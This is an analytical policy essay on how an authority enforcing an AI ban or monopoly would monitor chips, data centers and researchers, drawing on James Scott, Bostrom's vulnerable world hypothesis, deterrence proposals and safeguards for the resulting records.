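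The calculation wrongly assumes that each attack does the same amount of harm, regardless of the others. Some of the sites would be in countries with nuclear weapons, whose governments might retaliate after the first strike. The rule also compares attacking only with doing nothing, although the authority could ask questions, send inspectors or watch for longer. It could take these milder steps on weak evidence and require strong evidence before using force, but only if there is time. As hidden projects become faster, the authority has to choose between acting on weaker evidence and risking acting too late.

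The United States and Israel saw the same photographs of Syria's Al Kibar reactor but disagreed about whether to bomb it. American intelligence officials were highly confident that the building was a reactor, but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush declined Israel's request to bomb it. Israel, which considered the reactor a threat to its existence, destroyed it in September 2007.

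A wrong answer can lead to war, as it did in Iraq. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003, largely on the claim that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction, and the war killed well over 100,000 people. The American-led team that searched the country afterward reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and had ended its nuclear program in 1991. Intelligence agencies had missed the real program before 1991, so they were inclined to read ambiguous evidence as proof of another one.

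Access to a suspected site can make a false alarm much less harmful. In 1998, American officials suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. North Korea let a team visit in May 1999, after months of negotiation and alongside a large American donation of food. The inspectors found unfinished, empty tunnels that were unsuitable for the reactor the officials had feared. An AI monopolist with a similar suspicion about a rival's warehouse would have less to offer in exchange for a visit. Even a government with an innocent warehouse might refuse, to keep out spies or to avoid setting a precedent.

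## Comparing the watch with Scott's state simplifications

The inspectors who visited Kumchang-ri could correct a wrong record because the tunnels were empty regardless of what American officials believed. Scott was more interested in records that change the things they describe. A land register that officials draw up to identify taxpayers also settles who owns the land, because courts and police act on its entries. If an AI authority's records work the same way, they will affect science and industry even where no rival project exists.

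Scott did not discuss AI in *Seeing Like a State*, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI do not cite him in their draft treaty. Any likeness between a chip register and a land register is therefore an inference from reading the two works together, and neither Scott nor the MIRI team has endorsed it.

### Five features and four records

Scott lists five features of state simplifications. Officials record only facts of official interest, and they record them in writing, as words or numbers. The facts are usually static, describing a situation at one moment. Most are aggregate, such as totals and averages. They are standardized, so every case fits on the same scale. To produce such facts, officials choose a common unit, classify each case by it, and add up the results. Officials can learn things from the totals that nobody knew before, such as how tuberculosis varies with income and district.

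MIRI's draft treaty includes four records that an AI monopolist would also want: a compute threshold, a chip register, a list of approved training techniques, and a list of researchers. The table shows how closely each matches the features of Scott's state simplifications.

| Record | Official interest only | Written | Static | Aggregate | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Until officials revise it | Yes | Yes |
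| Chip register | Yes | Yes | For up to 90 days | Yes, but also itemized | Yes |
| Approved techniques | Yes | Yes | Until officials revise it | No | Partly |
| Researchers | Yes | Yes | Between interviews | Partly | Poorly |

The compute threshold fits Scott's account best. It reduces a training run, which may have occupied hundreds of people for months, to one number. Scher and colleagues use that number as a stand-in for the model's abilities. Scott cites the historian Theodore Porter on preferring a precise, repeatable measure to a more accurate one. The number leaves out the model's purpose, the quality of its data and the efficiency of its methods. A model that forecasts floods and one that writes malware could take the same amount of compute to train. MIRI's draft would exempt some uses, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

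The register would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the limit, and how they are connected. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, so it would be less static than a census. It would mainly leave out what people do with the chips. It could also contain errors with legal consequences, because a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Scott observes that an error in an official document can have more power than an unrecorded truth.

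Unlike the register, the list of approved techniques describes what people are allowed to do, which may differ from what they actually do. It would cover model designs, training algorithms, and ways of selecting data and dividing work among chips. It would leave out methods that do not change a model's weights, such as better prompts. It would also leave out what researchers know about why a technique works and when it fails.

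The list of researchers fits Scott's features worst and loses the most information. To estimate how many people to watch, Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in publications about six models, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5. The total was 2,708, which they raised to about 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish enough detail. A contributor list does not show who did the difficult work. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge budget to develop a frontier model, and an official with a list of 5,000 names could not tell from it who they were.

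Scott gives employment as one example of lost detail. People's working lives are complicated and may change from day to day, but in the statistics a person either has a job or does not. Under the employment monitoring in MIRI's draft, a former AI researcher who now teaches statistics and advises an old colleague in the evenings would count as a teacher.

Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for knowledge that comes only from practical experience. As evidence that organizations depend on it, he cites the work-to-rule strike, in which employees nearly halt production by doing exactly what the rules require. Training a large model probably depends on it too, since engineers have to judge which faults will pass and which will ruin a run. An authority cannot list this knowledge, and a rival cannot get it by stealing the code. Luan's 150 people presumably have a great deal of it, which is a reason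 to watch people as well as documents. But researchers gain it by trying things, so a rule that stops them from doing so will also limit how much of it they acquire.

### Changing the world to fit the record

Scott makes a stronger claim, that authorities remake the world to match their records. The people in the records do some of this remaking themselves. His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), published in the libertarian online magazine Cato Unbound, describes a French tax on doors and windows. Assessors could count these from outside, and the number was a good guide to a house's size. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and their health suffered for more than a century. In the German forests, officials did the remaking. An AI authority should expect remaking by both its own officials and the people it monitors.

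Under MIRI's draft, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. Inspectors would have to be able to reach each cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. Governments could not spread chips over more sites than inspectors could monitor, and would try to keep AI chips apart from other computers. These rules would make chips easier to monitor without making data centers work better. Officials could also slow the chips, or the connections between them, to make permitted work easier to distinguish from training. That is the closest parallel to planting trees in rows, because officials would be changing the hardware itself.

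Such changes can also benefit the people under observation. Scott compares a legible society to a modern beehive. Taking honey from an old straw hive usually meant driving off the bees, and often destroyed the colony. The modern hive has removable frames and a barrier that keeps the queen out of the honey stores, so a beekeeper can inspect the colony and leave it enough honey for winter. Monitoring would similarly benefit a data center's owner, because MIRI's draft would make owners switch off any AI chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

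The burden would vary by owner. Large data centers could stay in place and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already work that way. Losing physical access would matter more to a university laboratory that experiments with the hardware itself.

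Confining large runs to approved methods would change research more deeply. In the same Cato Unbound exchange, the technology scholar Timothy B. Lee described how film studios required DVD players to perform only the functions on an approved list. The list helped the studios protect their business, but it also blocked uses that had nothing to do with piracy. Lee was writing about copyright, but a list of approved AI techniques would restrict developers in the same way. Inspectors could read the code of a licensed run because its developers had given up every method not on the list. After some years, officials would have an accurate picture of how people train large models, mainly because the law had made developers conform to it.

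The draft also adopts the legal fiction that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. A weather service that trained too large a forecasting model without an exemption would fall into the same category as a secret weapons laboratory. This presumption means inspectors don't have to prove intent, but it replaces the developer's actual purpose with an official one.

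Turning research firms into product firms would simplify whole organizations. An auditor can check a company more easily if it has no legitimate reason to run training experiments. The think tank IFP proposed a milder policy in 2026. If automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk, the government would encourage companies to move computing power and staff into serving customers, building applications and making AI safer. IFP's purpose is to reduce risk while spreading the benefits of AI, not to make companies easier to inspect, but someone would still have to draw a line between research and product work. The two overlap, since researchers learn what to fix from customers' complaints, and product tests can produce training data. A company that separated them to satisfy an auditor would lose some of that feedback and data.

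### Where would research go?

People who know what officials are measuring adjust to it. Scott notes that when Florence took a census in 1427, suspiciously many residents gave ages just under 18, when taxes and military service began, or just over 60, when the head tax ended. Developers would have a similar reason to plan training runs just below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft requires a report. Officials could not see that cluster in their records, because developers would not have to report those runs.

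More seriously, researchers might change what they work on. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits, capped the total tonnage of battleships. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a country could have. Navies competed in cruisers instead, building many of them up to the limit, until a second treaty restricted cruisers too in 1930.

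Scher and colleagues foresee the same problem in AI. They warn that a ban covering only machine learning might encourage people to develop other kinds of AI, such as brain-inspired systems and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process like natural selection. The draft would let officials extend the ban to any of these fields that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Each extension would close a loophole and bring more of science under observation.

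American export controls offer partial evidence of how developers respond. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips according to both their speed and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then made the H800 for the Chinese market, a version of the H100 with slower connections that kept it below the limit. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, and its engineers wrote special software to use the slower connections efficiently. They also chose a design in which only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights are active for any one token. A common formula estimates the operations in such a run:

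total FLOP ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

With 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues use. If all 671 billion weights had been active, the run would have taken 18 times as many operations, although the model would probably have been better too.

DeepSeek's case shows that a skilled laboratory can work around a limit on one resource by using others better. It does not show that the controls caused all of this work, because designs with partly inactive weights are older than the controls, American companies use them too, and any developer likes to save money. The software for slow connections is the clearest response to the controls. These controls left efficiency research legal, whereas MIRI's draft would restrict it and a monopolist could forbid it to everyone else. Under either restriction, researchers who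 wanted to continue would have to work in secret or move to a field the rules did not cover.

Scott quotes the political scientist Donald Chisholm's conclusion that central coordination works when conditions are known and unchanging. Conditions in AI research are neither known nor stable, and a research ban is partly an attempt to stop them from changing.

### The case against the comparison

Counting chips leaves out much less than counting trees did. The foresters had to ignore most of the forest to count it, but Nvidia makes its H100s identical and gives each a serial number, and owners and customers already think of them in quantities. Converting different models into H100-equivalents does lose some information, particularly about memory, so MIRI's draft sets a separate memory limit for unmonitored clusters. Anything else the count omits about the chip itself is unlikely to matter to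 anyone as much as lost grazing and firewood mattered to German peasants.

The aims differ as well. Scott's worst cases, such as Soviet collective farms and forced resettlement in Tanzania, were attempts to reorganize how millions of people lived and worked. A ban on advanced AI would stop one activity and let most people carry on as before, with the AI models they already have. Similarly, nuclear inspectors count plutonium by the kilogram, but few people would say they are trying to redesign society.

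Scott also says that legibility does good. Reports from a network of sample hospitals enabled the US Centers for Disease Control to identify Legionnaires' disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS. A government that knows little about its society has to act crudely, whether it wants to help people or rob them. The same reasoning supports detailed monitoring of AI. IFP warns that unprepared governments could turn to draconian measures such as a ban on AI data centers, whereas better records would let the authority leave more people alone.

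The economist Brad DeLong raised a different objection in Cato Unbound, that places a state cannot read are not necessarily free. In 542 the Roman emperor Justinian complained that landowners were hiring away his soldiers for private use. Anoup, a tenant of the great landowner Flavius Apion, wrote to beg for help after his cattle died and called himself a slave, although he was legally free. The emperor's ignorance of conditions on the estates protected the landlord rather than the tenant. DeLong answered "perhaps" and "sometimes" to the idea that local arrangements shelter people from the state.

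DeLong's objection applies well to AI companies, though he did not mention them. The least legible part of AI development belongs to some of the richest companies in the world, and a register of their chips would take little from ordinary people. In his example, Flavius Apion had been a senior official in Justinian's own government, so the emperor depended on the kind of man he needed to control. An authority enforcing an AI monopoly would have the same difficulty if it recruited its inspectors from the one permitted project.

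Officials would also be simplifying a field that was already fairly uniform before anyone proposed a list of approved techniques. Most leading developers train some form of transformer on a few kinds of chip. Scott acknowledges that large-scale capitalism standardizes things as thoroughly as states do, as long as doing so is profitable. The political scientist Henry Farrell, whose blog post the magazine quoted, argued that global markets destroy local knowledge because they depend on standard categories of goods.

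These arguments make the comparison weak for the chip register, but they are less convincing for research, where nobody knows in advance which parts matter. The foresters cleared the dead wood and learned only from the resulting damage that the soil had needed it. An official who bans a training method cannot know what else it would have led to, and if nobody tries it, there may be no visible damage to learn from.

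Competition also lets people choose alternatives that a ban would forbid. Lee pointed out that people adopted internet standards because the standards were useful, and that they could try others. Similarly, the political theorist Jacob Levy wrote in a letter to Cato Unbound that a high price puts pressure on a landowner to sell, but not in the way that the Union Army put pressure on American Indians. A researcher who thinks transformers are a dead end can work on something else today at the risk of their career, but under a ban that decision could be a crime.

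A monopoly weakens the second objection too, because it would watch others to carry out a plan of its own. The permitted project would decide which abilities to develop, when to release them and who could use them. Even if its inspectors only counted chips, their work would make those decisions binding on everyone else. A treaty that stopped all its members equally would give nobody that power, at least until it lifted the halt.

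In his reply to the exchange, Scott wrote that coercion is a matter of degree and gave three examples. Language is among the least coercive standards, since anyone can coin a word and others can take it up. English common law, in which judges turn local custom into precedent, lies in the middle. He put the Dutch in Batavia, now Jakarta, at the coercive end. They labeled a loosely connected group of people "Chinese" and gave them separate courts, schools and headmen. After about 60 years, the label had become a real identity.

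The four AI records fit on the same scale, though Scott did not place them there. The H100-equivalent is closest to language, because analysts adopted it for their own convenience before any treaty required it. The compute threshold is more coercive, and the list of approved techniques is more coercive still. The list of researchers is closest to Batavia. Officials would decide who belonged on it, interview those people, follow their careers and restrict what they could teach or publish. This could turn a loose professional label into a separate legal status.

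### When software does the classifying

Scott's officials used categories that people could usually learn about and dispute. Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade described a newer kind of classification in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023). Their term "high-tech modernism" refers to using machine learning to organize social, economic and political life. The software sorts people into groups, as a bureaucracy does, but it finds the groups in data and adjusts them as new data arrives. The people it sorts often cannot see how their behavior affects the result.

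Several of the detection methods for AI would work this way. Kimpson's monitor learned to recognize permitted work from measurements of electric current, and companies search for distillation by looking for accounts that behave alike. Neither method depends on a fixed written category, so two of Scott's five features largely disappear. The danger becomes that nobody can inspect or contest the categories, rather than that they are too rigid.

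*Seeing Like a Data Structure*, published on Schneier on Security, applies Scott's ideas to software and adds that automated systems may make the world legible to a machine but not to the person in charge. These systems can also make errors that are hard to explain. Rinehart, who is white, found that Facebook had assigned him an "African-American multicultural affinity" for advertising, and a white colleague had the same label. Someone mistakenly labeled a "probable restricted researcher" could lose their job or be raided.

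The cruder records are easier for the people they cover to check and challenge. A developer can read a compute threshold, calculate whether a planned run exceeds it, and dispute an inspector's arithmetic. A researcher who disagrees with the list of approved techniques can at least see what is on it. Software that raises an alarm because someone's work resembles forbidden work may catch more rivals, but it gives an innocent person much less to check or challenge.

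### Scott's four conditions for disaster

Scott argues that simplified records cause disasters only in combination with other conditions. In his account, the worst disasters required four conditions together: an administrative ordering of nature and society through such records, which makes large-scale social engineering possible; a high-modernist ideology, which supplies the desire for it; an authoritarian state with the force to carry it out; and a civil society too weak to resist.

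A detection regime clearly meets the first condition. It would give officials a common unit for measuring hardware, a list of sites, a list of permitted methods and at least a partial list of people. Scott calls such tools unremarkable and says that welfare and freedom depend on them as much as a despot's plans do.

High modernism is an uncritical faith that experts can use science to redesign society. MIRI's draft doesn't fit, because it assumes that scientists don't understand advanced AI well enough to build it safely, and it describes its own numerical limits as guesses. A monopolist fits better, since it would claim that one organization can be trusted to develop the technology for everyone, but how closely it fits would depend on its behavior. The MAGIC proposal includes a promise to pause whenever safety is in doubt, which makes it more cautious than the planners Scott describes. A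 monopolist that treated AI as a tool for central economic planning would be a much closer match.

Watching for rival projects could give a state a reason to take emergency powers, though it does not make the state authoritarian. Scott found that authoritarian states arose most readily in war, revolution and economic depression, because emergencies discredit the old order and help new rulers seize power. A government that believes a hidden computer could kill everyone is also facing an emergency. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds or the limits of restricted research at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The council would start with two members, each with a veto, and one of them, China, is already a one-party state. A monopolist would have no equal partner to veto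 its decisions.

A monopoly at home differs most from a monopoly abroad in the civil society it faces. In the United States, people who objected to the regime could go to court, and MIRI itself published a paper in September 2025 on the constitutional challenges that model licensing and research classification might face. AI companies have money and lawyers, and their employees have shown they can organize. By IFP's count, more than 1,300 of them signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development. Scott thought even high-modernist plans could lead to useful reform where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens.

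Researchers and companies in other countries would have much less protection. They could not vote for the monopolist's government, and its courts might not hear them. Scott notes that late colonial rule occasionally met his fourth condition, because officials had ambitious plans for a society and could override popular opposition. An authority that enforced its AI monopoly abroad by armed force would have a similar relationship with the people there, even if it were a democracy at home.

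## Who does the watching, and how much of society becomes visible

The smaller a dangerous AI project can be, the more people the authority would have to watch. It could start with the chip suppliers and widen its search only when it had to.

| Whom the authority watches | Roughly how many | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers | about ten companies | How many chips exist and who bought them |
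| Data centers | up to 1,300 above 10 megawatts, or 30,000 above 0.1 | Where the chips are and what they calculate |
| AI researchers | 5,000 to 70,000 | What people are working on, and with whom |
| Owners of ordinary graphics cards | probably over 100 million | What people run on their computers at home |
| Everyone | about 8 billion | Almost anything people do |

Watching the suppliers exposes almost nobody's private life, because these companies already record what they sell. People further down the table have less to do with frontier AI, yet the authority learns more about each of them.

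As the compute threshold falls, the authority has to watch the smaller projects further down the table. Training an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would occupy about 800 H100s for a year. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the project shrinks quickly.

| Years from now | Hardware needed to finish in a year | Where it would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 H100s | A small data center |
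| 1 | 130 H100s | A shipping container |
| 2 | 22 H100s | A server room |
| 3 | 4 H100s | One server in an office |
| 4 | 4 gaming cards | A hobbyist's workshop |
| 5 | less than 1 gaming card | An ordinary gaming computer |

The last two rows assume that a top gaming card does about a sixth as much work as an H100. They probably overstate the danger, because gaming cards have much less memory and some efficiency gains help only large clusters. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as MIRI's draft assumes, the hardware needed would shrink to a single gaming card in nearly eight years instead of about five. For now, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification, most ordinary processors and graphics cards outside data centers are too weak to need monitoring. But states will eventually have to widen their definition of AI hardware as algorithms improve.

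Watching the people in the last two rows of the table used to take too much labor. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 citizens. The same ratio worldwide would require about 44 million employees. AI can now do much of this work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes the resulting dramatic fall in the cost and labor of surveillance.

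### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known discussion of watching everyone is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom 2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. Motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

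In Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", anyone could make a nuclear weapon out of glass, metal and batteries. Universal surveillance would be necessary because one person could cause mass destruction, the method would be public, the materials would be too common to withdraw, and threats of punishment would not deter everyone. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may be beyond deterrence, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. Surveillance would work only if the preparations were visible, distinguishable from innocent activity, and slow enough for the police to intervene.

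AI does not meet these conditions as long as a dangerous project needs thousands of chips. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in a different category, where the danger comes from the incentives of a few powerful actors. He thinks such dangers call for global governance, and he is less sure that domestic surveillance would help. His argument therefore supports watching everyone for AI projects only if dangerous projects become about as small as those in the last rows of the table.

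To show what intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a device around the neck with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag." Its cameras and microphones continuously upload encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers.

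Bostrom calculates that the system could cover the world for less than 1 percent of global output if it cost $140 per person a year, which is an assumption about future prices. Covering the 2019 population at that price would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, slightly over 1 percent of that year's output at market exchange rates but under 1 percent after adjusting for price differences between countries. The real cost would depend heavily on false alarms. If each tag raised one false alarm a year and an officer needed five minutes to dismiss it, the world would need about 370,000 full-time officers, or about 135 million if each tag raised one a day.

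Bostrom warns that despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, a majority could impose its views on everyone, and people might become bland and guarded. He adds that a world government would be a single point of failure, because if an extreme ideology captured it, nobody could try an alternative. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, and suggests starting with partial measures, such as closer oversight of biotechnology.

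He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower could in theory be enough if it became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else. He also considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, since a new danger might allow only hours or days to react. He acknowledges that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intends to use the system that way.

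### Replies to Bostrom

Some critics doubt that the danger justifies the remedy. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) was skeptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warned against relying too much on governance. In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) argued that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and concluded that worldwide real-time surveillance is not currently a good idea.

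Surveillance might also create the enemies it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the people who would destroy civilization. The paper's example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence for this, but such an effect would make surveillance less effective. If surveillance caught 99 percent of plotters but made ten times as many people plot, the number who escaped would be a tenth of what it would be without surveillance, rather than a hundredth. A monopolist would have a similar problem if its treatment of researchers drove some of them to join hidden projects. Ćirković would rather map in advance which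 lines of research lead to dangerous technologies, so that governments could control those instead of watching everyone.

Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that measures taken in humanity's name could become the practices of a "global security elite", working within existing international hierarchies and serving the strongest states. An AI monopoly would fit this description closely, because the state that defined the danger to humanity would also own the permitted project.

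Another reply is that surveillance looks for the wrong thing. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that civilization could collapse without any villain, because its systems depend on one another more and more. If a system needs all of its N parts and part i fails with probability F_i, independently of the others, then:

chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − F_1)(1 − F_2) … (1 − F_N)

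A system that fails when any one of its 100 parts fails has a 63 percent chance of failing, if each part has an independent 1 percent chance. Monitoring people would not detect this kind of danger. A worldwide monitoring system would itself depend on networks, software and chips, and could be fragile in the same way.

The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, suspects there are better solutions than Bostrom's but takes the proposal seriously enough to ask how to improve it. Nielsen suggests aiming for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. Nielsen sees plenty of room for improvement, because most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight and seldom divide the work among people with different motives. But Nielsen observes that surveillance is more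 naturally a monopoly than computing is, so the choice of who runs it is especially important.

### One authority, mutual inspectors or rival spies

A single authority could combine chip records, satellite images and informants' reports from every country, and could search without anyone's permission. Nobody outside it could check its conclusions. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), governments could end up with an entrenched totalitarian regime if they responded to AI's dangers with intense surveillance and kept AI in the hands of a trusted minority. Past dictators needed millions of willing functionaries, whom AI could replace. A dictator's death also gave reformers a chance, but AI could stay in place after the dictator died.

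States that inspect one another could learn just as much about the sites they visit. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would question employees, examine hardware and have AI agents search "troves of company data" for violations. Each government would have some reason to restrain its inspectors, because the other side's inspectors would be in its own laboratories. This would protect governments and large companies better than individuals, since Washington and Beijing could agree to watch a researcher in a third country who had no say in the agreement.

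Rival powers could also restrain each other without an agreement, through spying and threats of sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project, and that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

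Their ladder of escalation begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and then open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants. The last two steps are missile strikes and, finally, threats against targets unrelated to AI. To limit the damage, they recommend building large data centers far from cities. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, since a government would want to show that a data center was only serving customers.

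MAIM requires far less watching than a ban on every small project, because spies can concentrate on the few projects that might produce a dominant AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think an unknown flaw in iPhones or Slack would be enough to spy on most companies. But the targets would not know what the spies had seen, so they could not correct a mistake. A technician who misread a message about a test run could set off an attack.

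Hendrycks and colleagues consider a monopoly project unworkable for the same reason. While the monopolist searched for rivals, its own huge compound in the American desert would be obvious to satellites and open to attack, and China would not wait for it to succeed. Burying the computers would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and the project would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

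*Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticizes the deterrence proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It says deterrence is worth considering if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance were imminent, but argues that it could not stop AI progress permanently and could lead to war. If projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only credible threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence also depends on recognizing a decisive advance in time, but many important algorithms need too few chips to attract a spy's attention.

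Policy analysts in Washington have begun to discuss such attacks openly. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a September report by Jacob Stokes of the think tank CNAS. Stokes calls for the United States to prepare options, up to bombing Chinese data centers, in case China develops human-level AI first. He suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

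### How much openness can a rival survive?

Even a government that obeys an agreement may have good reason to keep inspectors out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that problems with monitoring prevent most arms control deals. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. A deal is possible only if:

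openness needed to verify ≤ openness the watched state can safely allow

Weapons inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War also learned about Saddam Hussein's security services and military sites. American intelligence used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. The Iraqi government therefore had reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not it was hiding weapons.

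A monopoly makes both parts of the condition harder to meet. The monopolist needs more openness than most treaty members do, because it can't tolerate even one successful rival. The watched state can safely allow less, because the inspectors work for a power that intends to stay stronger and accepts no inspection in return. An accurate list of data centers and leading researchers would be as useful for attacking a country's AI industry as for monitoring it. If no level of openness satisfies both states, the monopolist has to rely on spying or force, or make membership attractive enough that the other state no longer sees the monopolist as an enemy.

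Sealed checks report only whether a site complied, so they provide the same assurance while exposing less. Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors for this purpose and call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. AI inspectors would keep a site's code and data secret much better than its location, although satellites can already find most large data centers.

### What else could officials do with the records?

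Even a government that trusts today's inspectors has to consider who might get their records later. Scott's most disturbing example in *Seeing Like a State* is a map that Amsterdam's statistics office produced in May 1941, a year after Germany invaded the Netherlands. Each dot represents ten Jewish residents. Officials compiled it from a compulsory registration of Jews and from the city's population and business registers, which existed for ordinary administration. Scott connects the map with the deportation of about 65,000 people. The same information could have helped officials deliver food to those families, but in his account, Dutch records let the Nazis carry out their murderous purpose efficiently.

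Lists of scientists can also be used for something other than their original purpose. In March 2007 the United Nations Security Council named Iranians whose assets governments should freeze because of their links to the country's nuclear and missile programs, including the physicists Fereydoon Abbasi and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Abbasi survived a bomb attack in 2010, and assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020. No public evidence shows that the attackers needed the list, and intelligence agencies surely had their own. But AI researchers would still have reason to worry about a register of the 500 most important people in their field, especially if a hostile government could steal it.

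A chip register is less personal, but it would show an attacker what to bomb and a government what to seize. Records of what chips are doing would reveal which companies were close to a new product. A monopolist's own AI project would compete with some of those companies, so it could profit from the records without breaking any rule about their use. Conversations kept to detect distillation would be the most dangerous collection, because they would include medical, legal and political questions that have nothing to do with building AI.

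### Which safeguards would help?

Sealed checks are the best protection for information that inspectors need to test but not keep, such as training code. They do not protect the chip register or the list of researchers, which are useful only if officials can read the names and addresses. Whoever controls the tests could also change what they look for. For example, a system that checks conversations for forbidden AI research could start checking them for criticism of the government.

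Under split custody, several independent bodies must agree before anyone can open a record. Bostrom discusses a version called "structured transparency", which would also limit each official to the information needed for a particular decision. Suppose each of three custodians has a 10 percent chance of falling under bad leadership in a given decade. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three fall is 0.1 percent. If one coup or invasion would capture all three, the chance is still 10 percent. Splitting the Amsterdam registers among three Dutch ministries would have achieved little after the invasion. Custodians in rival countries would be safer, but a monopolist would not trust any rival with a veto.

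Expiry dates can apply to the data or to the law. Deleting conversations after a few days would keep a future government from reading years of them. But the chip register has to stay current for as long as the ban lasts, so deleting old entries would not protect the present owners. The Dutch resistance tried to destroy Amsterdam's population register in March 1943, but burned only about 15 percent of the cards, and the deportations of Jews continued into 1944.

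An expiry date gives legislators a chance to reconsider a law, but they often extend it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress widened the government's power to demand business records until the end of 2005, then kept renewing the provision until 2020. A government can also withdraw a promise of confidentiality when it most wants the data. During the Second World War, Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer reported in 2007 that, during the suspension, the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

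The most reliable safeguard is not to collect the information, but this becomes harder as dangerous projects need less computing power. A rule that covers only large data centers needs no records about gaming computers. If a dangerous project can run on a gaming computer, the authority must either collect those records or accept that it will miss rivals.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Some writers would accept that rivals will exist, and would prepare society to cope with them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to unfold over decades, because people and organizations adopt new tools slowly, and they think humans can keep control. In their view, policies to stop AI from spreading are hard to enforce, concentrate power, and leave society dependent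 on a few systems that might all fail in the same way.

They would put many defenses where the harm occurs. A model that writes a persuasive email usually lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief, but a spam filter can check the email's sender and links. DNA manufacturers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can keep backups in case of a cyberattack. None of these measures requires knowing who owns AI chips.

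Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related case in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up technologies such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software, which favor defense over attack without strengthening a central authority. He also ran nine online polls asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by a decade or let one group monopolize it. Majorities chose delay in all nine, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The respondents were mostly his followers and similar audiences, so the polls are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

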